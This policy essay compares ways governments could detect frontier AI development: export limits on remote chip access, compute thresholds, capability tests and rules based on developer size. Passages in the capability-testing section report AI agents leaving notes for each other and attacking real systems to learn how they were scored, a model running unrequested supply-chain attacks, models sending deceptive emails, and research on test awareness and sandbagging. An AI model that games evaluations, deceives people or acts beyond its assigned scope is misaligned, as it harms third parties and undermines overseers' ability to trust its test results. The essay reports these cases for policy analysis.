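TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits, the limit therefore corresponds to

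12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

That is the top speed of about 758 H100s. Five racks of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, are enough to exceed the limit. If chips at the limit ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second, or 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. The table shows how long they would need for training runs of different sizes.

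| Training compute | Time needed at the limit |
|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 127 days |
| 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP (Kimi K2.5) | 224 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 386 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 10.6 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 53 years |

This limit is sensible for a government worried about runs of 10^25 FLOP, because a developer would need nearly four times as much computing power as it allows to finish such a run in 100 days. The revoked American order required reports only on clusters more than 130 times larger than the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the bureau never enforced, would have let one customer import more than twice the limit each year without a license.

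The limit is looser for developers who train with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both. If the chips still reached 40 percent of their top speed, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months.

More efficient training methods will weaken the limit further. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, then a year from now the 758 H100s at the limit could train a model as capable as today's 10^25 FLOP model in 39 days. A lower limit would soon cover ordinary customers, since renting 758 H100s already costs only about $12 million a year at the price Heim and Koessler assume.

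Like other limits on capacity, this one can't distinguish training from inference. A Chinese company that uses 1,000 H100s to answer customers' questions exceeds the limit, but one that trains a model on 700 for two years does not. The rule does exempt "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or content to show users, as long as they don't generate anything new.

### Licensing compared with reporting

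The rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and any information it produces is a by-product. Officials can learn about a planned supply of computing power from a license application before the chips arrive, and they can ask questions before they decide. But a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. Its customer may turn to smaller providers or Chinese chips, and the American government may then know less about the customer's training than it did when that training ran on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia.

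A reporting rule would allow the training as long as the data center reported who the customer was and the amount of computing. Companies would have less to lose by answering honestly, so officials should learn more, but they would be tolerating the training that the licensing rule is meant to prevent.

The new rule contains two reporting duties, and neither covers Chinese AI training. The monthly reports on American-owned buyers in the five countries identify the parties and their ultimate parent companies. Anyone who uses the exemption for recommender systems has to report the Chinese or other restricted company's name, the computing provided and the checks performed, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The bureau will therefore hear about a Chinese training run only if somebody applies for a license or an insider reports it. Sellers and data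 centers keep the records of most customer checks in their own files until the bureau asks for them.

Data centers that already provide restricted companies with more computing than the limit must obtain a license by the 90-day deadline, 17 February 2027, if they want to continue without risking future export restrictions. If they all applied, the bureau would have a one-time list of which data centers serve large Chinese customers and how much computing they provide.

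However, the bureau has given them a reason to stay quiet. It now claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips to a data center whose main user is a restricted company, and it encourages companies in violation to report themselves. A data center that applies for a license may give the bureau evidence against itself. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers find it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

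The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. If a court agreed, the bureau could probably still license the chips but might lose its authority over the service. A clear reporting duty passed by Congress would be a safer source of information.

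Oversight would probably work better if reporting were required above a fairly low compute threshold and a license only above a higher one. Officials would still have to ask the developer or examine the data center's logs to learn how much compute went into a particular model.

### Chips that leave their declared buyer

When somebody diverts chips, the exporter's records list a buyer who no longer has them. Licenses for the five added countries will at least give American officials a declared buyer for more shipments, so they know whom to ask if chips go missing.

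Malaysia may provide information as an importer of AI chips. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the reported imports with American export documents, and the number of chips with the electricity they draw. If a data center reported 10,000 chips but used only enough power for 4,000, the rest might be idle or have gone elsewhere. Other governments could use these figures only if Malaysia shared them.

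Chips with location verification would make such discrepancies easier to investigate. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require a location check for advanced chips sold abroad. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when its term ends in January 2027.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request, the chip must be within 500 kilometers. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Beijing, but not from one in Singapore. A slow answer is weaker evidence, since a busy network could have caused the delay.

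A location check would help with diversion but not with rented computing, because a rented chip is where the seller declared it.

The number of chips that smugglers divert is hard to estimate, and Epoch's ownership estimates leave them out. But diverting even a small share of chips matters for a fixed threshold. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 2,900 H100s, about 0.02 percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates existed at the end of 2025. If smugglers had diverted one chip in a thousand, the buyers together would have had enough for five such runs at once.

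Legal sales leave better records than smuggling. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the conditions for licensed sales of certain chips to China. The conditions include a cap on volume, third-party testing and checks against unauthorized remote access. The American government therefore learns who bought the chips and how many. But each sale also adds to Chinese developers' computing power, so better information is a fairly weak reason to approve one.

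### Chips made outside American control

A Chinese company can also design its own chips. If a foreign manufacturer makes them, that manufacturer knows what it produced and for whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and the November rule require chip manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

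The rule gives American officials information about advanced chips made in countries such as Taiwan, but it also burdens companies that aren't under suspicion. Lawyers at Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel that don't already have the bureau's approval, because Israel isn't on the rule's list of trusted countries.

If a Chinese factory makes the chips and a Chinese data center uses them, American export law produces no useful record, because the factory, the designer and the data center answer to the Chinese government. The bureau warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks violating American rules. The warning doesn't help the bureau find those chips, and it may make users less willing to disclose where they are.

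Outsiders can still see the largest sites from above. Epoch puts Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, more than 100 times the limit in the remote-access rule. If all of that hardware could work on one training run at 40 percent of top speed, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days.

For now, much of what outsiders know about individual Chinese training runs comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the 6 × N × D rule to these figures gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Epoch's estimate. This method works well for companies that publish such figures because they want researchers to use and trust their models. But any of them could stop publishing, and a secret military project would not release the figures at all.

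Relations between the governments affect all of these sources. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A government that sees chip tracking as part of an effort to hold it back is unlikely to volunteer its records.

### What rival states would have to prove

If a state refuses all cooperation, other governments can estimate the size of its largest visible data centers and some of its chip imports. They can't reliably learn what runs on those chips, how many more chips are in small or secret sites, or what the state's unpublished models can do. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few such states, unless they have so much untracked hardware that tracking the rest no longer achieves much.

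Even if a state cooperated with an agreement to limit training and declared every chip, it would still have to convince its rivals that it had hidden none. Military data centers make this difficult, because a state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out even if there are no AI chips inside. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips, which makes other governments' declarations harder to believe.

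The inspectors' count would have to be very accurate. Suppose a country has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. At 40 percent of top speed, the missing 15,000 chips could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, five times the European threshold. The strictest treaty proposal bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that fewer than 300 missing chips could exceed in the same time. Inspectors would have to account for 99.98 percent of the country's chips to rule that out.

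Such a count would need production records from every factory that makes advanced chips, including those in states the agreement restrains. Barnett doesn't expect anyone to soon find a way to make advanced chips without huge factories, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. A treaty that allowed inference and small training runs would need monitoring that could recognize a forbidden run without exposing company or military secrets. Each side would have to trust that the other couldn't tamper with the monitoring. If they didn't, they could give each other full access to the work on every chip. As a last resort, Barnett suggests that states could switch their chips off or disconnect them and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. A shutdown is much easier to verify, but the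 state loses everything it was using the chips for, including ordinary services unrelated to dangerous models.

An agreement would probably have to cover research as well, because as methods improved, a smaller number of hidden chips would be enough to matter. Barnett proposes tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This depends on the researchers staying in participating countries, and it becomes much less useful if AI systems can do the research themselves. States would also have to prove that they had no secret research programs, which is as hard as proving that they have no hidden data center.

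These checks need to be in place before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because a state that later deleted the model could not prove to its rivals that it hadn't kept a copy.

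## Can tests of a model's abilities replace the compute count?

A government that can't count a developer's chips may still be able to test the developer's model. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, which indicates danger more directly than the amount of compute used in training. They don't rely on the link between compute and ability, which is imperfect and weakens as training methods improve. A dangerous model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, but a good test could identify it. Tests can also clear large models that turn out to be harmless.

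Tests can't fully replace the compute count, because testers have to know that a model exists and get access to it first. A compute threshold can alert officials while a model is still being planned.

### How a capability trigger works

Under a capability trigger, duties depend on a model's test results. The regulator chooses a harm to prevent, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers. Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they choose a substitute task. They might give the model widely used software and ask it to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in the software to break in.

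The testers then set a pass level and fix the conditions, including the model's tools, its time limit, the number of attempts and whether the developer's safeguards are on. If the model passes, the rule might require the developer to protect the parameters better against theft or limit who can use the model.

A mistake at any of these steps can make the score a poor measure of the danger. The task may be easier than a real attack because no defender is watching, or harder because the model has no human expert to help it.

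Even a well-chosen test has a margin of error. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the 95 percent margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose the pass level is 50 percent and a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, or 45 percent. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the model's true rate could easily be above the pass level. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points. A regulator can allow for this error by setting the pass level well below the point of danger, but this causes more false alarms.

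### Executive Order 14409

The main American example is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It contains no compute figure. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber abilities and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The determination does not cover biological or chemical abilities.

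The order attaches no duties to the designation. A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies. It may also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order states that these provisions authorize no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government therefore learns nothing through this process about the models of developers that don't participate.

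Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, quotes a source who said that the government in effect relies on companies to know when they are building such a model. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed which models it covers.

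It is also unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks didn't establish that the program was fully operational or that companies had begun supplying models through it.

The government has meanwhile acted on particular models by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Fortune (2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June at the government's request, and more widely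 on 9 July.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing, even though they are called voluntary. That is a fair description of the pressure on companies, although the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The events also show that a government can act on a model's abilities without comparing its compute with a legal threshold. But Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, so officials didn't have to discover them.

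Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that publishing the secret benchmarks could reveal to adversaries which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that outsiders can't learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Developers can't plan around a test they haven't seen the way they can around a compute threshold, because they can calculate before training whether a run will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

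### Designation under the EU's Annex XIII

In the EU, a model's abilities are already the legal test. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, says this power extends to models the Commission hadn't known about and models whose developers failed to notify it.

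Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria that the European Commission must consider, including model size, data, compute and the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text. The criteria also include benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that typically underlie AI agents, but it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

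Annex XIII sets no threshold score for ability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so a model with unremarkable benchmark scores could still qualify if it works unusually well without supervision. This makes it harder for developers to avoid designation by lowering one score, but also harder for honest developers to predict whether their models will be designated. European designation brings binding duties, unlike the American designation.

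The panel that issues the alerts has 60 independent experts with two-year terms, and its work includes model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. It held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Such a panel can readily assess a released model or a published claim, but it has no obvious way to learn about a model that a company uses only internally unless the company or an employee discloses it.

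### OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra

Developers also set capability thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Critical models need safeguards during development as well as before release.

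On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first model at that level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group.

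OpenAI made the classification itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provided some outside evidence on 28 September. It had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others install. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned scope. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives a rate of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These results support the view that Astra is unusually dangerous, but they don't directly test whether it meets OpenAI's definition of Critical.

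The first public warning came 25 days before the classification. By then, staff were already working with the model, and most of the pre-training had presumably finished. A compute threshold would have given an earlier signal, but it couldn't have identified hacking as the ability to worry about.

| Trigger | Who decides | Basis | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA | Classified cyber benchmarks | The developer may give the government early access |
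| EU designation | European Commission | The Annex XIII criteria together | Binding duties on systemic risk |
| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI | Its own tests and judgment | Its own safeguards and limits on access |

### Testing before training ends

A test before release can come too late, because a developer may already be using the model internally. For example, OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, back to May 2026, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for each other (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The agents later attacked real systems. A thief could also steal a model's parameters before any release test.

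Executive Order 14409 allows developers to submit models under development, but officials reportedly told companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Testing later versions makes the results more relevant to what customers will receive, but loses much of the warning that earlier tests could provide. The framework would reportedly limit employees' access to the model during the 30-day review, which reduces the danger from internal use that month but not in the months before.

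Developers can instead test during training, since they regularly save copies of the parameters. In a 100-day run with tests every ten days, a suitable test should reveal a new ability within ten days of its appearance. But a half-trained model hasn't been through post-training, so it may seem less able than it is. Testers would have to fine-tune each copy first, which takes time and compute.

Another way to get an early answer is to forecast from smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used this method to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted the equation

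−(average of ln pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and the fit determines a and k. Suppose the left side is 4 for a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and 2 for one trained with 10^24. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves it, so the forecast at 10^26 is 1. The typical pass rate would rise from about 2 percent to 14 percent and then 37 percent. Before starting the largest run, a developer could therefore expect the resulting model to exceed a pass rate of 30 percent.

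Forecasting a model's abilities from tests of smaller models works only for abilities that improve smoothly. Tests of the smallest versions of GPT-3, for example, would have given little sign of the jump in arithmetic ability in larger versions. Forecasts also use training compute as an input, so an official who wanted to check one would still need the compute count.

### Choosing which models to test

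A voluntary program covers only the developers that choose to take part. The American framework leaves out open-weight models, and a Washington lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese ones. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

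Testers don't need the developer's cooperation, however, once a model's parameters are published. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published results from cyber tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models.

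Testing an open-weight model after its release is useful even though it comes too late to prevent the release. The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models suggests that defenders still had some time before anyone could download a model that matched the best closed ones. Testers can also fine-tune an open-weight model or remove its safeguards, as an attacker might, without asking the developer for a special version.

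The number of open-weight models makes it hard to test them all. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that their behavior and security properties may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Anyone can publish a modified version of an open-weight model, and testing the original doesn't establish what the modified version can do. A regulator could run cheap automatic tests on many releases and reserve expert testing for the few with high scores. Training compute still helps in choosing which untested models to test.

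### Scores depend on tools and effort

A model's test score depends partly on the setup around it, including its software tools and the computing available for each attempt. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving each task in one attempt fails a test with a 50 percent pass level. With 14 independent attempts per task and a reliable way to recognize success, the same model solves about 51 percent of the tasks and passes. A pass level therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the number of attempts.

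Results from different tests can be hard to reconcile. In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security placed seven models in its own system of four cooperating agents and asked them to find planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, did best, finding 93 percent of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 percent per run. The other closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, also did worse than DeepSeek's model.

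This suggests that a large American lead on one cyber test can disappear on another. It is consistent with the Kimi K3 results, because the models and tasks were different. DeepSeek's lead is small, because each test environment contained 14 flaws, so 93 and 86 percent correspond to 13 and 12 flaws. The company tested the models in a system it had designed itself and didn't include any Anthropic models in the comparison.

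Costs varied more than scores. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures leave out parts of a full scan and depend on the provider, but an almost fortyfold difference would matter to an attacker with little money. A test with an unlimited budget could give both models similar scores despite this difference. A regulator would therefore do well to test at several budgets and repeat the tests when better tools appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

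Testing a model with generous tools and no safeguards gives a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve with it, but the test can become dangerous. The British institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute has since been building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

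### Models that recognize a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. The true rate of awareness could be higher, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

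Later models have the same problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model's alignment. In brief early testing, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. An agent that learns how a test is scored may be able to earn a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

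Evaluation awareness is a greater problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model that recognizes a hacking exercise still has to write a working exploit to pass it. The main danger for a capability trigger is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly on the test. A developer might also train a model to sandbag.

Testers can make sandbagging harder by fine-tuning the model on correct solutions and then testing it on new problems. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the ability without the password. But those models weren't trying to resist the fine-tuning, and the method requires fine-tuning access, which outside testers often lack.

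### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could solve some of these access problems. They are outside experts who work within a company and have continuing access to its unreleased models, training records and staff. They could fine-tune saved copies of a model while it is still being trained, compare its reasoning in tests with its reasoning in ordinary use, and check that the version tested is the one the company deploys.

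In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to them. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The European Commission seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk in its *Call for participants*. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an earlier workshop about outside evaluators' qualifications and independence.

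American companies have also promised a weaker form of outside checking. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six of them agreed, under a voluntary accord of 29 September, to monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and that a committee of each company's board should meet by the end of January to review compliance.

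None of the milestones CNA lists includes sending an auditor's findings to the government. An auditor hired by the company also depends on it for pay and access, and may hesitate to call a valuable model dangerous. Barnett's permanent government inspectors would be more independent but would need legal powers the accord doesn't provide. Embedded evaluators are practical at only a limited number of companies, so a government would have to decide which developers need them before it knew what their next models could do.

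## Could the developer's size, spending or conduct serve as the trigger?

A government that wants evaluators inside AI companies could choose the companies without examining any particular model. Ball, who doubted compute thresholds in 2024, takes this approach with Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose rules that apply to a company based on its own characteristics, such as its research spending, and have five to ten American companies in mind.

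### Why regulate the company?

A law about models has to define what a new model is. Developers constantly fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software, so it is hard to decide which changes should require a new report. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would instead report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or using. It would also report big decisions in between, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

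Compute may also become harder to count. If a model keeps learning after its release, a regulator has to decide whether all the computing used to run it counts as training. A model above the threshold might discover a better architecture, which its developer could use to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they expect different states to answer them differently.

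Some dangers don't come from any single model. A thief could steal a secret training method instead of a model's parameters, or an insider could sabotage a company's security systems. Two of a company's models could also be more dangerous together than either is alone, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent that knows little about biological weapons and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge.

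Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole firms because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, since what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier.

They also argue that capability triggers give developers a reason not to run tests, since a worrying result would bring new duties. A spending trigger avoids this problem because a company's spending doesn't depend on what its tests find.

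Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could count only spending on compute or combine spending with a compute threshold. At the compute price Heim and Koessler assume, a tenth of that $1 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP for one final training run, so the sample rule would cover roughly the same kind of developer as the current American compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their rule to need less frequent updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

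### Evasion and the developers left out

A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be fairly obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This answer is good for American companies but weaker for foreign ones whose accounts an American court can't easily obtain.

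The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small for the rule to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate. They argue it would still be necessary, because the largest developers would continue to create new risks and the public would still need to understand them. To address risks from smaller developers, they suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, but admit they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate the risks that remain.

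They describe this as a possible future, but open-weight models lag by only four months on average, which suggests that at least general abilities already spread quickly. If dangerous abilities spread as fast, a rule for the largest companies would help governments learn early that such an ability exists, but they would learn little about who acquires it next.

### How California and Illinois use revenue

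The state laws that consider a company's size combine it with a compute threshold. In California and New York, duties begin at 10^26 operations, and heavier duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 counts gross revenue from the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

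The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same two tests. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Revenue alone therefore never brings a developer under either law. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a largest model of 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties. A start-up with no revenue and a model of 2 × 10^26 operations has the basic duties, and takes on the heavier ones the year after its revenue passes $500 million. A California Assembly committee analysis calls the Californian law a "very light-touch approach", and the revenue test helps keep it so by sparing small companies the heavier duties.

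Illinois adds two duties for large developers that could give the state more information. From 2027 they must file a disclosure statement like New York's, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor each year, whose pay can't depend on the findings, and send the state a redacted copy of the report. But companies that don't file won't appear on the list, and the audit only covers whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework, which may not reveal every danger.

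Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a company to escape the test by splitting itself up, but it also includes income unrelated to AI. Aramco, the oil company with a model on Epoch AI's list of large training runs, would meet the revenue threshold on oil sales alone. The revenue test could also miss a start-up that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a frontier model before it sold anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that start-up as soon as it planned to spend the money.

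### Six signals compared

California's law has useful criteria for judging such tests. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The table applies the first and last of these criteria to six signals. It also shows which developers each signal misses and how the signal can mislead.

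| Signal | Known before training? | Who can check it? | Whom does it miss? | How can it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes, for the previous year | Financial auditors and tax authorities | New companies, developers that give models away, state projects | It includes income unrelated to AI |
| Research spending | Yes, if planned spending counts | Auditors with access to internal accounts | Efficient developers, secret budgets | Companies decide what to call AI research |
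| Total chips owned or rented | Yes | Chip sellers and cloud companies | Developers below the limit, owners of smuggled chips | The chips may only be answering customers' questions |
| Number of users | Only for earlier models | Mainly the developer | Internal models, and open-weight models on other people's machines | A weak model can be very popular |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Yes, for earlier work | The developer, or evaluators inside it | Developers that don't measure or disclose it | The result depends on how the developer defines research |
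| Serious incidents | No, except from earlier models | Victims, investigators and the developer | Dangerous models that haven't yet caused visible harm | Developers with better monitoring report more |

A company's chip total is the only one of these signals that outsiders can estimate reasonably well before a model exists, at least for the few companies that own most of the hardware. The other financial signals are available mostly to officials with legal access to a company's books.

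User numbers measure how many people a failure could affect. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system with hundreds of millions of users. An attacker who planted malicious text in its training data could disrupt businesses across the economy, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities. A large user base is a good reason to require reliability and security, but user numbers are little help in judging a model that only its developer uses.

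A government could use the share of AI research done by AI systems as a sign that its other thresholds are about to become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that frontier developers are trying to automate much of their research, and that automated research might find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year instead of threefold, it would drop below a fixed threshold in about half the time. A sharp rise in automation could therefore be a reason to review a compute threshold early.

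However, this share is difficult to define. If AI systems write 90 percent of a laboratory's code while people choose every experiment, AI's share of the work is 90 percent when measured by lines of code but zero when measured by research decisions. A regulator would need one definition for all companies, and someone with inside access to check that they apply it. Even then, a high share might reflect routine work that doesn't speed up progress much.

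### DeepSeek and the limits of size

DeepSeek shows that a developer can be important without appearing large on these measures. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a tenth of the compute threshold set by California and Illinois. Unless DeepSeek has trained another model with much more compute, it isn't a frontier developer under either state's law, whatever its revenue.

A law that used revenue alone could also fail to cover DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so other companies can sell access to them without DeepSeek earning anything. A model could spread widely this way while its developer's revenue stayed below $500 million. DeepSeek would also struggle to count the model's users, since many would never contact the company.

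A spending test doesn't solve this. At the price Heim and Koessler assume, the compute to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost about $6.8 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan count DeepSeek among the frontier companies that copied OpenAI's method for training reasoning models, yet their sample rule would cover it only if it spent about 150 times the cost of that training run on research in a year.

The real budget might be that large. To find out, California officials would need reliable financial accounts from DeepSeek and any affiliates in China, and they have no easy way to get them.

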